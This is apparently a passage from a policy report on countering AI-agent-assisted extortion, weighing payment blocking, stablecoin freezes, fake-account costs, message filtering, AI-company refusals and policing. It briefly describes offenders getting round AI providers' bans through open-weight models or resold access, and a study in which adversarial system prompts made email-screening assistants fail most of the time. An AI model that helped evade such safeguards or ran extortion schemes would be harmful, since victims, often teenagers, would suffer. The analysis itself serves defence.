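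By this test, cash-out is the strongest candidate, and criminals' own prices support that. Launderers openly sell stolen cryptocurrency at discounts of up to 10–20%, according to a chapter of Chainalysis's 2026 report republished by Asia Times. At that discount, cashing out the median 2025 ransom of about $59,600 would cost $6,000 to $12,000. The average price criminals charge each other for access to a company's network fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*.

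A costly service is a chokepoint only if few providers offer it and criminals struggle to replace a provider they lose. The best evidence on this comes from spam.

### Three banks behind most spam

Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, in *Click Trajectories* (2011), studied which companies spammers depended on. Between August and October 2010 they collected almost a billion links from spam and picked out the sites selling medicines, fake luxury goods and pirated software. They then placed more than 100 orders and identified the bank that received the payment for 76 of them.

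Only 13 banks appeared, and three of them handled the payments for over 95% of the goods advertised in spam, assuming each seller used the same bank on all its sites.

Other parts of the business were concentrated too. One Russian registrar, a company that sells web addresses, had registered almost 40% of the advertised sites. But a spammer who lost an address could buy another for under a dollar from any of about 900 registrars. Opening a new account to take card payments took days or weeks, and the researchers found no provider who would do it in under five days. The researchers kept placing orders for another four months. Many sellers changed banks in that time, but only one new bank appeared.

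Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American banks refuse card payments to the few banks that served spammers. By making a test purchase, defenders could identify a seller's new bank faster than the seller could open another account.

### What happened when card networks acted

Card payments gave defenders a way to put pressure on the seller's bank, which has to cover the refund if a customer disputes a payment and the seller has vanished. Banks therefore charge risky sellers high fees and commonly hold back 10% of their revenue for 90 to 180 days. In 2011 Visa tightened its rules and raised its fines. Companies whose products were being counterfeited began making test purchases and complaining to the card networks, which identified the seller's bank and told it to act.

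In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) measured the results of blocking payment routes. Over two years they tried to place 676 orders with 25 programmes selling medicines and 15 selling pirated software. When a programme stopped using an account, they checked where their next payment to that programme went.

| Next payment | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
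|---|---|---|
| Same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No purchase succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints drove sellers to other banks but barely changed the share who could no longer take payments at all. The result differed by trade. Among software sellers, purchases stopped after 6 of 16 accounts with complaints and 8 of 44 without. Among medicine sellers, the figures were 4 of 32 and 26 of 141, so complaints made no visible difference to whether they stayed in business.

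McCoy and colleagues attribute the gap to how thoroughly the complainants worked. One large software company pursued every programme that sold pirated software and every new account those programmes opened. Soon afterwards, a member of a Russian-language forum wrote that all of those programmes had closed. Savage (2013), who worked on both studies, reported that 90% had closed and that new ones shut down quickly. The medicine trade was larger and more profitable, and complaints about it were less comprehensive. It survived, although one advertiser complained that Visa was "burning us with napalm".

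A seller who found another bank could still lose the money the old bank was holding back, often more than $1 million. The test purchase behind the complaint cost a few tens of dollars.

Sellers responded by screening out test buyers. Some phoned new customers or demanded photo ID, and one advertiser said only about 10% of his orders were then going through. Others mislabelled payments. Sellers labelled close to 90% of medicine payments correctly in 2010, but by mid-2012 they were mislabelling nearly 70%. By 2016, payment processors that served counterfeiters were sharing blacklists of suspected investigators, according to McCoy (2016).

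Investigators of extortion don't need test purchases, because every victim receives payment instructions and could pass them to a bank the same day. But a frightened victim may go to great lengths to find another way to pay, while someone buying pills can give up if paying is awkward.

### Coins with an issuer and coins without

Cryptocurrency made extortion payments harder to block because a bitcoin payment goes directly from the victim to the criminal. No bank is liable for a refund, and nobody can hold the money back. Ransomware gangs still take most of their payments in bitcoin, according to *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* from Chainalysis.

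Most criminals eventually want ordinary money, so the exchanges where people trade cryptocurrency for it became a new chokepoint. An exchange that checks its customers' identities can freeze their accounts. Stablecoins, which are tokens that a company issues and keeps worth a fixed amount, usually one dollar, became another chokepoint. Tether and Circle, which issue the two largest, USDT and USDC, can freeze their tokens at any address.

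The theft from Binance on 29 October 2026 showed how fast stablecoin issuers can act. Tether froze its first $971 million 37 minutes after the thieves had taken most of the money, and Circle froze $823 million three minutes later, according to Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026). The frozen total passed $2.3 billion within an hour of the alarm, according to Chowdhary's *How Binance, Tether and Circle froze $2.3 billion in an hour* (2026). That was about 91% of the stolen USDT and USDC, based on figures in White's *Binance hacked for around as much as $5.5 billion, some frozen*. But the thieves also held about $2.4 billion in bitcoin and ether, which have no issuer to freeze them.

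Extortion victims can't expect the same speed. Binance noticed its loss at once and was large enough to get the issuers' attention, while a person who has paid $500 may take days to tell anyone. Even when a case is serious enough for a freeze, the money is sometimes already gone. *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) examines freezes on Ethereum, one of the main public ledgers, up to August 2025. It reports that at least 7.3% of the frozen USDT addresses and 18.7% of the frozen USDC addresses were empty when the freeze took effect.

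Issuers also freeze mostly large sums. Tether froze $3.29 billion at 7,268 addresses between 2023 and 2025, according to AMLBot's *Stablecoin Freezes 2023–2025*. That averages about $450,000 per address, equal to 900 payments of $500, although a few very large freezes could account for much of the average. Tether froze only about 2,400 addresses a year for all types of crime, a small number compared with the extortion complaints that the FBI alone receives. Small payments may be easier to freeze once an offender has collected many of them at one address.

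*StableAML* (2026) reports that freezes have made illicit payments more expensive and easier to trace, and that offenders respond by moving money through more wallets before cashing out. The extra transfers mostly take computing, so agents could make them cheaper.

Freezing also depends on the issuer's choices. In ICIJ's *Cryptocurrency giant Tether is wildly profitable*, former prosecutor Erin West criticised Tether for letting money flow through Huione, a Cambodian group that the US Treasury has named as a major money-laundering concern. Freezing too readily would hurt innocent people. Tether has unfrozen only 3.6% of the addresses it has ever blocked, according to *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?*, a guide by the law firm EMM Legal. This could mean Tether rarely makes mistakes or that its mistakes are hard to overturn. In 2025 it permanently destroyed more than half of the USDT it had frozen,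 so a wrong decision can be expensive to put right.

### Laundering networks

Offenders who don't trust exchanges can pay a launderer. Chainalysis traced $16.1 billion through Chinese-language laundering networks in 2025, about a fifth of all the laundering it identified. The Senate Banking Committee's *National Security Advisory* cites both this figure and a TRM Labs estimate of more than $100 billion for the same kind of network. The two firms are probably counting different things, since their figures differ more than sixfold, so neither is a reliable measure of the networks' size.

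Even the lower figure suggests that extortion is a small part of these networks' business. The $820 million that Chainalysis traced to ransomware in 2025 equals 5% of what it traced through the networks. If ransomware revenue doubled and all the extra money went through them, their business would grow by about 5%. Competition between extortionists is therefore unlikely to raise the price of cashing out by much, at least for criminals who are paid in cryptocurrency.

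Chainalysis has seen scammers use exchanges less and these networks more, and suggests this is partly because exchanges can freeze money. It also calculates that money flowing into the networks has grown 7,325 times faster since 2020 than money flowing into exchanges, but this figure isn't very informative because the networks started from almost nothing.

Huione's online marketplace, where launderers advertised to customers, was for years one of the two largest of its kind. The US Treasury acted against the group, Telegram removed some of its channels and Cambodia revoked its licence. The launderers moved their advertising to other platforms, according to The Record's *Chinese money launderers moved more than $16 billion of illicit crypto*. Much of the launderers' advertising was concentrated on Huione's marketplace, but the marketplace was easy to replace, like the Russian registrar that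 served the spammers.

Sanctions on Tornado Cash, a service that mixes many people's cryptocurrency to obscure where it came from, had a longer effect. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (2025) found that some of the disruption faded after the US removed certain addresses from its sanctions list, but legal uncertainty still put people off using the service. Sanctions alone probably deter launderers who advertise stolen money less than they deter legitimate users, because those launderers have no reputation to protect.

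### Why small payments are harder to stop

Individuals often pay by routes that don't involve a cryptocurrency exchange. For example, young people who file complaints with the FBI use gift and prepaid cards far more than cryptocurrency. The table shows who could intervene on each route. Most of its entries on individuals' payments are based on reasoning, not measurement.

| Route | Who can block it | Last chance to block it | Evidence of effect | How criminals adapt |
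|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin, used for most ransoms | An exchange, at either end | When the exchange sends the coins or pays the criminal | Scammers use exchanges less | Launderers |
| Stablecoins | The issuer | Before the criminal swaps them for another coin | About 91% frozen in the Binance theft | More steps between wallets |
| Bank transfer or payment app | The payer's or recipient's bank or app | Before the recipient withdraws the money | Banks start reversing a mule's transfers after one or two | More mules |
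| Gift card | The shop or the card issuer | Before someone spends the card | Not measured | Launderers accept gift cards |
| Cryptocurrency cash machine | The machine's operator | Before the machine sends the coins | Not measured | Not measured |

A $500 extortion payment is hard to stop because it looks like millions of legitimate payments. Suppose a bank handles 10 million $500 payments a month and 1,000 go to extortionists. A check that catches 90% of the extortion payments and wrongly flags 1% of the rest produces 900 correct alerts and about 100,000 false ones. If reviewing each alert costs $10 in staff time, the bank spends about $1 million to stop $450,000 in extortion payments.

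Large ransoms are much easier to pick out. Suppose 1,000 companies that have never bought cryptocurrency each try to buy $400,000 of it, and 10 of them are paying extortionists. The same check produces 9 correct alerts and about 10 false ones. Reviewing them takes $190 of staff time and stops $3.6 million in ransom payments.

The bank could also use AI to review alerts. At five cents each, reviewing all 100,900 would cost about $5,000. But the bank would still delay or question some of the 100,000 customers who had done nothing wrong, and cheaper review reduces that burden only if it is also more accurate.

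A payment app may detect extortion more easily by looking at the recipient than at the sender. One $500 payment from a student looks normal, but an account that receives first-time payments from 50 students in different cities does not. An app that holds both accounts can check for that pattern, while a shop that sells gift cards sees only the buyer.

### Warnings, delays and refunds

A bank can also check with the customer before it sends the money. *I Didn't Want That!* tested warnings about deceptive post-purchase offers in an experiment with online shoppers. Passive warnings worked no better than no warning, while an active intervention significantly reduced the share of shoppers who fell for the offers. So a notice at the bottom of a payment screen probably does much less than a question the customer has to answer.

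The experiment is a weak guide to extortion, because those shoppers didn't know anything was wrong. A sextortion victim already knows the recipient is a criminal, so a warning that "this may be a scam" adds nothing. It would be more useful to tell victims that most offenders don't carry out the threat, and that people who pay may face another demand.

Delaying a payment gives the victim time to tell someone or to notice that the threat is a bluff. It could also frighten victims facing a deadline, and some will look for a faster way to pay. If a bank blocks half of all payments to extortionists and half of those victims then pay by gift card, the bank has stopped only a quarter of the money. Shops and payment firms therefore need to introduce delays at about the same time.

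Reimbursement rules, which make banks refund customers who have lost money to criminals, give banks a financial reason to find suspicious accounts, much as liability for refunds made card-processing banks wary of spammers. The effect should be greatest if the bank that receives the money has to pay part of the refund, because that bank opened the money mule's account. But rules written for victims of deception may not cover someone who knew they were paying an extortionist. Full refunds could also make some victims more willing to pay.

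### How much blocking is enough

Blocking a share of payments cuts offenders' income by the same share, but it may do much less to reduce the number of people they threaten. If banks and exchanges stop 30% of payments, the average gain from a victim who gives in falls from $500 to $350. If each failed attempt costs $0.20, offenders then need 1 in 1,750 targets to give in to break even, instead of 1 in 2,500, so it remains profitable to threaten almost all of the same people.

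Defenders would have to stop about 98% of payments to bring the break-even rate for an offender with agents back to the 1 in 48 of manual work. Blocking fewer payments could still persuade some offenders to quit, because they also have fixed costs, a risk of arrest and other ways to earn a living. The pirated software trade collapsed when defenders kept closing accounts until almost nobody could get paid, and that is a better model for the effect of blocking payments than a modest loss on each sale.

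Payment controls do nothing about a harasser who wants no money, but they can affect people who sell harassment. *Undermining Cybercrime* (Pandey, Brunt and McCoy, 2017) studied the leaked database of a service that knocked websites offline for paying customers. After researchers and police disrupted its use of PayPal, the service moved to Bitcoin, but customers who had paid by regulated methods were unlikely to follow. Someone who wants to annoy a rival may not bother to learn a new way to pay, so blocking payments could also reduce hired swatting, though it probably wouldn't stop the most determined customers.

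Agents may also make cashing out cheaper. Chainalysis reports that the launderers who sell stolen cryptocurrency at a discount already run largely automated services, which took an average of 1.6 minutes to clear their largest transfers in late 2025. By comparison, Tether's first freeze after the Binance theft took 37 minutes. Mules still work mostly by hand, because each one has to use their own bank account or wallet. Launderers who rely on them are slower with small transfers. Agents could handle the messages that recruit and direct mules, but each mule would still need a real identity and have to be willing to risk prosecution.

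Analysts can watch for this change by tracking the prices launderers charge. If the 10–20% discount on stolen cryptocurrency shrinks while police pressure stays the same, cash-out is probably getting cheaper, and defences that rely on it being expensive will weaken.

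## Defend on platforms and in AI services

Banks and exchanges can act only once a victim has decided to pay, but social networks, messaging services and AI companies can act earlier. The same test applies to their defences. Most of these raise the cost of reaching a stranger, which agents have lowered. To restore the break-even density of manual work, they would have to raise an agent's cost per target from less than $1 to more than $10. Platforms can also keep offenders away from people who would pay, or weaken the threat. Those defences cut the offender's income, as blocked payments do, so they work however cheap an attempt is.

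### The price of a fake account

Most platforms make a new user enter a code sent to a phone number. Vendors with thousands of SIM cards sell these codes to people who want fake accounts. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports that in the year to July 2025 a code cost an average of $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, because of SIM card prices and photo ID rules. A code cost 26 cents in the United States and 10 cents in Britain. The global average was 10 cents for Instagram and $1.02 for WhatsApp.

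How much this adds to the cost of each target depends on how many strangers the account reaches before the platform removes it.

| Price of the account | Removed after 50 strangers | Removed after 2 strangers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 0.2 cents each | 5 cents each |
| $4.93 | 10 cents each | $2.47 each |

If the offender's other costs are 20 cents a target, the most expensive combination raises the break-even density from 1 in 2,500 to about 1 in 190. The other three combinations leave it at 1 in 1,700 or lower. An expensive phone check therefore achieves little if the platform is slow to notice abuse, as does quick removal if a new account costs ten cents.

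Strict SIM card rules in one country do little to protect its residents on Facebook or Instagram, where an account registered abroad works just as well for an attacker. The rules help more on WhatsApp and Telegram, which show the phone number and therefore the country. Platforms can also reject suspicious numbers. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with numbers from one large vendor and over 90% of the time with numbers from another. Much of the gap came from whether the numbers belonged to physical SIM cards or to bulk services for businesses, which many platforms now block.

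### What account removals achieve

Meta regularly announces how many accounts it has removed. Meta (2026) said on 4 December that it had worked with law enforcement to remove over 1.8 million suspected sextortion accounts in three months. The accounts had suspected links to gangs in Nigeria and Ivory Coast, and Meta deleted another 59,000 belonging to three networks, according to CP24's *Meta removes 1.8 million ‘sextortion’ accounts from Nigeria, Ivory Coast* (2026). Meta made a similar announcement in July 2024 about roughly 63,000 Instagram accounts, according to Michigan Public's *Meta takes down thousands of Instagram and Facebook accounts linked to sextortion* (2024).

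At ten cents a code, replacing 1.8 million accounts would cost $180,000, less than 2% of the losses sextortion victims reported to the FBI in an average quarter of 2025. Offenders also lose their conversations and established profiles, but agents make those cheaper to rebuild.

Reports of financial sextortion to NCMEC kept rising after the 2024 removals. The new reporting law explains some of the increase, and there might have been even more reports without the removals.

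The number of accounts is also a poor measure of how many people were in danger. ABC News' *Meta takes down thousands of Facebook accounts running sextortion scams from Nigeria* describes one network, removed in 2024, in which about 20 people ran about 2,500 accounts, or about 125 each. Meta said most of the scammers' attempts had failed. An analyst would learn more from the number of strangers a typical account had messaged before Meta removed it.

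Independent tests suggest that many fake accounts last for weeks. In autumn 2025 a NATO research centre paid about €252 for likes, comments and other activity from more than 30,000 fake accounts. PPC Land's *Cheap bots overwhelm platforms despite years of detection promises* reports that four weeks later most platforms had left the majority of them running, but the Russian network VKontakte had removed 96% of those identified. The other platforms could probably remove many more, although an account that sells likes may behave differently from one that befriends teenagers to extort them.

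### Limits on contacting strangers

Some platforms restrict whom an account can approach. According to Meta's *New Tools to Help Protect Against Sextortion and Intimate Image Abuse* (2024), users under 16, or under 18 in some countries, could receive messages only from people they were already connected to. Meta also hides the message button on teenagers' profiles from accounts it suspects of sextortion. An offender can still try to become a connection. Meta's *Our New Education Campaign to Help Protect Teens From Sextortion Scams* (2024) describes how Instagram blocks suspicious follow requests or sends them to a spam folder, based on signals such as the account's age.

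Hiding friend lists weakens a sextortionist's threat. Sextortionists often use a victim's list of followers to show whom they could send the pictures to, and Meta now hides these lists from accounts that behave like scammers. In Selten's model, a victim who values secrecy at $3,000 and puts the chance of release at 50% would pay up to $1,000. If hiding the list cuts that chance to 20%, they would pay at most $500. This works only if the victim knows that the offender can't see the list, and if the offender hasn't found the same friends on another site.

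These protections help only if they work and users can find them. *TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat, and YouTube are failing kids with broken safety features* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reports a study of 86 child-safety features on those four services. The study found that more than half were broken, hard to find or missing.

In October 2025, WhatsApp began testing a monthly cap on messages to people who haven't replied. It hasn't disclosed the threshold, according to Betti, who runs a trade body for mobile companies. If the cap is 100 messages, an offender who contacts 10,000 strangers, nine in ten of whom don't reply, would need 90 accounts. At $1.02 each, the accounts would add about one cent per person. The cap does more against harassers, because their targets rarely answer. Sending 1,000 unanswered messages would take ten accounts, roughly doubling the $10 that an agent would cost.

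Such limits are stronger when they apply to each owner rather than each account. Meta's *Upcoming changes to messaging limits* explains that all the phone numbers a business uses on WhatsApp now share one allowance, so buying more numbers doesn't let it send more. To do the same for private accounts, WhatsApp would have to work out which ones belong to the same person.

### Why postage failed for email

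Spam burdens recipients more than senders, so people have long proposed charging senders for each email. But Laurie and Clayton estimated in their slides that a one-cent charge would total $91 billion a year. In 1992 Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed that the sender's computer instead solve a puzzle that is slow to solve and quick to check. People who send a few emails would hardly notice, but a spammer would run out of computing time.

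Laurie and Clayton, in *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work* (2004), calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be to deter spammers. They assumed that a spammer's computer costs $1 a day to run and has to earn another $1 in profit. At 0.1 cents an email, the highest price spammers had charged advertisers, the computer would need to send 2,000 emails a day. A puzzle that takes 43.2 seconds would limit it to that number. An ordinary computer sent about 60 emails a day, not counting mailing lists, so the limit seemed to be about 33 times what honest users needed. But spammers would buy machines that solve the puzzles up to four times faster. Making the puzzle harder to allow for this would cut the limit to about 8 times what honest users needed.

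Spammers could also hijack other people's computers. If they controlled a million, reducing spam to 1% of legitimate email would require a puzzle that takes 346 seconds per email, which limits each machine to 250 emails a day. That limit is only about four times what a legitimate user's computer sends on average. Many people also switch on a computer just to send their mail, so they have less time to solve puzzles than spammers' machines, which run all day. Laurie and Clayton examined the email logs of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider and found that, applied hour by hour, the limits would have hindered 5% to 13% of legitimate users.

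Critics accepted the arithmetic but wanted to require proof of work from fewer people. Adam Back, who invented the hashcash puzzle, pointed out that a system could require it only for messages to people who don't know the sender. Laurie (2004), in *Proof-of-work analysis*, replied that this might change the calculations but would add a lot of complexity. Liu, in *The Economics of Proof-of-Work* (2007), proposed easy puzzles for senders with a good record and hard ones for newcomers and known spammers. Liu cites data in which 30% of email came from internet addresses not seen before, and over 95% of that email was malicious. Gardner-Stephen, in *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange*, proposed requiring proof of work only for messages that a filter already suspected.

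### Whether postage could work now

Charging senders to contact strangers is easier on a messaging platform today than it was for email in 2004. A messaging company runs its entire network and already knows who is connected to whom, while nobody runs all of email. But a small charge would do less to deter extortion by agents than to deter spam, because extortion needs far fewer messages for each person who pays.

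The table shows what share of people would have to pay $500 for an offender to break even, assuming that a bluff costs 0.05 cents to send and that an agent spends 20 cents on each failure.

| Charge per new contact | Bluff email | Agent that talks to each target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 2,500 |
| 0.1 cents | 1 in 333,000 | 1 in 2,500 |
| 1 cent | 1 in 48,000 | 1 in 2,400 |
| $10 | 1 in 51 | 1 in 50 |

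A one-cent charge would probably end mass bluffing, since the payment data imply there may be as few as one payer per 1.1 million emails. It would barely affect an agent that holds conversations. Requiring senders to do computing work would be an even smaller obstacle, because Laurie and Clayton's 346-second puzzle costs 0.4 cents at their price of $1 a day for a machine.

Few people would pay $10 to write to a new classmate, but more might put down a $10 deposit that the recipient can return. Liu lists deposits among the early proposals. Honest senders would usually get their money back, and offenders would lose it nearly every time. Hijacked accounts would still be a weakness, because the real owner would supply the deposit, just as the owners of hijacked machines would have supplied the computing time.

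### Filtering messages that are all different

The simplest spam filters look for repeated text, which works well against bluff emails but not against messages that agents vary.

Filters that look for typical wording still have some value. Australia's online safety regulator received more than 2,000 complaints of sexual extortion in the second half of 2025 and criticised platforms for declining to use language analysis that recognises offenders' well-known scripts, according to AdNews' *eSafety Commissioner* (2026). Edwards and Hollely found that those scripts changed little over a decade, so language analysis would catch offenders who keep using them, though it will catch fewer once agents vary the wording.

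AI filters can judge emails by their meaning. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) cites a model that was trained only on older phishing and ordinary emails and scored 91% on 333 personalised phishing emails written by AI. The score, called F1, combines the share of malicious emails a filter catches with the share of its alerts that are correct. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) tested two large language models on real emails and rewritten versions of them. The models detected phishing well, but the results depended on whether they also saw metadata, such as who sent the message.

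Account details and contact patterns are likely to remain useful for detecting extortion longer than any particular wording. A platform can see that an account is two days old, that it has written to 50 teenagers who don't know one another, or that it shares a device with accounts already removed for extortion. None of this requires reading the messages, so it also works on encrypted services. Agents can make accounts look established by keeping them active for months, but they can't easily hide that an extortionist has to approach many strangers. Offenders who approach fewer people from each account need more accounts, so the price of an account matters more.

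Stricter filters also make more mistakes. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items people posted on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. For 200 billion items, 0.1% would be 200 million. Slowing down a suspicious account or asking its owner for proof of identity harms an innocent user less than deleting the account.

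### Blocking copies of an image

If an offender has someone's intimate picture, the victim can try to block it before it spreads. One such service, StopNCII.org, uses the victim's own device to compute a fingerprint of the picture, a short code that stays nearly the same if someone resizes the image. The victim sends only the code, and participating companies block uploaded images that match it.

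Image matching works best against an offender who has only one real image, because the offender can't easily replace it. It also gives the victim a reason not to pay, since the offender may be unable to post the picture where the victim's friends would see it. But it works only on services that take part and can access the image, which rules out encrypted ones.

Forgeries get past fingerprint matching more easily because a newly made picture isn't on any list. If the offender sends the picture as a threat, the victim can register it, but the offender can make another that doesn't match for a few cents. Reports involving generative AI rose from 6,835 in the first half of 2024 to 440,419 in the first half of 2025, according to NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a wake up call* (2025). These reports cover every kind of child exploitation that involves AI, and much of the 64-fold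 rise probably comes from changes in what companies report, so the count doesn't show how many forgeries extortionists use.

Platforms can also try to stop victims from sending real pictures. Instagram has tested a feature that uses AI to detect nudity in teenagers' direct messages, CP24 reports. If it works, it removes the offender's strongest evidence, but it does not prevent forgeries made from school photographs.

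### Duties to remove images

The Take It Down Act, a US law signed in May 2025, made it a crime to knowingly publish real or forged intimate images of someone without their consent. Since 19 May 2026, it has also required platforms to remove such images and known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request, according to the FTC (2026), the US consumer protection agency that enforces this requirement. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) explains that the law covers most websites and apps where users post content, with a penalty of $53,088 per violation.

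A penalty that large gives platforms a reason to act. If handling a request costs $10, that is cheaper on average than ignoring it whenever the chance of a fine is more than 1 in 5,300. Victims can use an FTC website to report platforms that miss the deadline. The FTC says it has also sent warning letters to 12 companies whose tools turn ordinary photographs into nude pictures, because the companies appeared to have no process for requesting removal.

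The 48 hours begin only when the victim asks for a published picture to be removed, so the law limits the damage more than it weakens the threat. The duty to remove identical copies also helps little against forgeries that differ from one another. If an agent posts 200 different forgeries and each request takes five minutes, the victim needs almost 17 hours to report them all. Platforms could reduce that time by letting victims report an account or a whole set of pictures at once.

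The European Union's ban on AI "nudification" apps, which create fake nude pictures of real people, began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It is too early to measure the effect. The ban should deter someone who wants to humiliate a classmate but would not go to much trouble to do it. But a professional extortionist can run an image model on a private computer, where no app store or payment company can intervene.

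In the United States, Minnesota passed a similar ban, and Elon Musk's xAI has sued to block it. Masnick (2026), who condemns the apps, argues that the law is far too broad and probably unconstitutional. A narrower law would be easier to defend in court but might be easier for developers to avoid.

### What AI companies can refuse

AI companies can train their models to refuse criminal requests, monitor how customers use them, and ban offenders. Refusals work badly against requests for writing. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) points out that a good phishing email differs from a marketing email only in its intention. A single friendly message in a sextortion chat looks even more innocent. Companies have a better chance of noticing a customer who runs hundreds of fake personas, because that pattern is unusual even when each message looks harmless.

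Bans can stop an offender and sometimes identify one, as in the cases Anthropic has described. How much they raise costs depends on the offender's alternatives. An offender can switch to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and nobody can monitor or ban that user. The offender can also buy illegally resold access, which the NCSC has reported. Banning a resold account hurts the reseller, who can try to open another. If switching doubles the cost of a conversation from 20 to 40 cents, the offender loses less than 1% of the profit in the example used to test the payment defences.

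Refusals are a bigger obstacle to breaking into companies, as in the case Acronis investigated, but open-weight models are improving. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Its predecessor scored 33%, so an offender who switched to the new model would still get a much more capable hacking tool.

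When an AI company leaves material out of a model's training data instead of training the model to refuse, an offender has to teach the published model the missing skill and can't simply talk it out of a refusal. However, this method can't remove the ability to write a convincing letter or keep up a friendly chat, because customers want models that do both. AI companies can therefore do more about ransomware than about sextortion.

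Analysts can track the price of resold access. If offenders pay more than the official price, they are probably paying for something that safeguards deny them elsewhere. If resold access sells at a discount, the safeguards probably hinder them little, although stolen accounts can also be cheap because the thief paid nothing for them.

### Assistants that screen messages

The target can also have an AI model read incoming messages and hide or flag the dangerous ones. An assistant on the target's phone can do this even for encrypted messages, because the phone has to decrypt them to display them.

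Screening can reduce an offender's income much more than a small charge does. In the group of 10,000 people where 1,000 would pay $500 each, an offender with agents made a profit of $498,200. Suppose assistants block nine out of ten first messages. The offender still spends 3 cents on each first message, plus 17 cents on each person who receives one and doesn't pay. Only 100 people now pay, and profit falls to about $49,500.

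That assumes the people who would pay are as well protected as everyone else. If mainly cautious people install assistants, most of the targets the offender loses would never have paid. In the extreme case, where only people who would never pay have an assistant, screening saves the offender money. Platforms should therefore switch screening on by default, at least for teenagers.

Assistants can also fail badly. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) tested AI models that handle email and found that their reliability depended heavily on their instructions. With instructions chosen to expose weaknesses, the models failed more than 97% of the time, while people fall for roughly 9% to 20% of simulated phishing emails. People's mistakes also vary, but a million phones with the same assistant share the same weakness, so an offender who found it could reach all of them until the developer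 fixed it.

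## Defend through law and policing

Using agents doesn't shorten prison sentences, so raising the expected punishment looks useful for defenders. In the earlier example, the chance of arrest times its cost to the offender was $2 per person attacked, ten times the cost of a failed attempt by an agent.

But if offenders attack ten times as many people and police make no more arrests, the $2 drops to 20 cents, and the break-even density falls from 1 in 227 to 1 in 1,250. Cheap attacks can therefore weaken deterrence even if the law doesn't change.

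Cheap AI agents also produce cases that police find hard to pursue. An offender who takes $500 from ten people in each of 40 countries has stolen $200,000, but only $5,000 in each country. If one victim in ten complains, each country's police receive, on average, one complaint about $500. Only forces that pool their complaints would see a case large enough to justify an investigation.

### Denial-of-service attacks for hire

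The best measurements of how policing affects a cheap, automated crime come from denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Services called booters sell a month of such attacks for $10 to $20, often to teenagers. Researchers run decoy computers that booters use to relay traffic, so they can count attacks that victims don't report.

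Collier, Thomas and colleagues, in *Booting the Booters* (2019), modelled weekly attack counts from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for the upward trend and seasonal variation. They found five periods when attacks fell well below the model's prediction, each close to a police action, a court case or the closure of a market. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, in *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025), applied a similar method to four datasets to study two later waves of seizures.

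| Event | Change in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums, a large hacking forum, closes its booter section, October 2016 | −30% | 13 weeks |
| British court sentences a teenager linked to the booter vDOS, December 2017 | −24% | 3 weeks |
| Police seize the booter Webstresser, April 2018 | −21% | 3 weeks |
| US court sentences an author of the Mirai attack software, October 2018 | −40% | 8 weeks |
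| FBI seizes 15 web addresses and announces three arrests, December 2018 | −32% | 10 weeks |
| FBI seizes 49 web addresses, December 2022 | −20% to −40% | About 6 weeks |
| FBI seizes 13 web addresses, May 2023 | No clear effect | – |

Chance could explain some of the matches, because Collier and colleagues found the drops first and then matched them to a timeline with a dozen events in under three years. The 13 weeks after HackForums acted also include an international operation in December 2016 that led to 34 arrests. Differences between countries make a real effect more likely. After the Webstresser seizure, attacks fell in the United States and much of Europe but did not change significantly in Russia. Attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled, probably in revenge for the Dutch police leading the operation.

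*DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) independently studied the December 2018 seizures, using traffic from an internet exchange and two internet providers, and also found only a temporary reduction. The effect in December 2022 may also be overstated, because attacks often dip around Christmas. Two of the four datasets show a significant fall at Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown.

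Of the 48 booters seized in 2022, 25 returned, typically within a day, and all of those seized in 2023 returned. The new sites attracted 80–90% fewer visitors than the old ones. But the two largest booters survived both waves and attacks still recovered, which suggests that customers found other suppliers.

A 30% drop in attacks that lasts six weeks prevents about 3.5% of a year's attacks. To keep attacks down all year, police would need eight or nine equally successful waves, but the second wave had no measurable effect. Agents will probably make it harder to keep attacks down, since they can help an operator rebuild a site.

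Warnings may be better value. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts telling people who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing, while attacks on American targets grew faster than before. The campaign cost a few thousand pounds, according to Vu and colleagues, and its effect disappeared soon after the adverts stopped. Such adverts raise the punishment people expect without any extra arrests. They should work better on casual harassers who don't realise they are breaking the law than on extortionists, who already know they are.

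### LockBit and the gangs that followed

Police did more lasting damage to LockBit, the ransomware gang whose systems they took over in February 2024. Trend Micro's *Operation Cronos Aftermath* attributes 25% to 33% of all ransomware attacks in 2023 to LockBit. The gang was running again within a week, but its revenue fell by almost 80%, according to Chainalysis figures in *Inside LockBit* (2025). *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* reports that LockBit's average payout then fell from about $30,000 in 2024 to about $5,000 in 2025.

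A ransomware gang needs affiliates to trust it with their share of the money and victims to trust it to delete their data, while a booter's customers risk only a few dollars. LockBit could replace its servers in days, but police had exposed its affiliates and shown that it kept data it had promised to delete. That could explain why the damage to LockBit lasted years instead of weeks.

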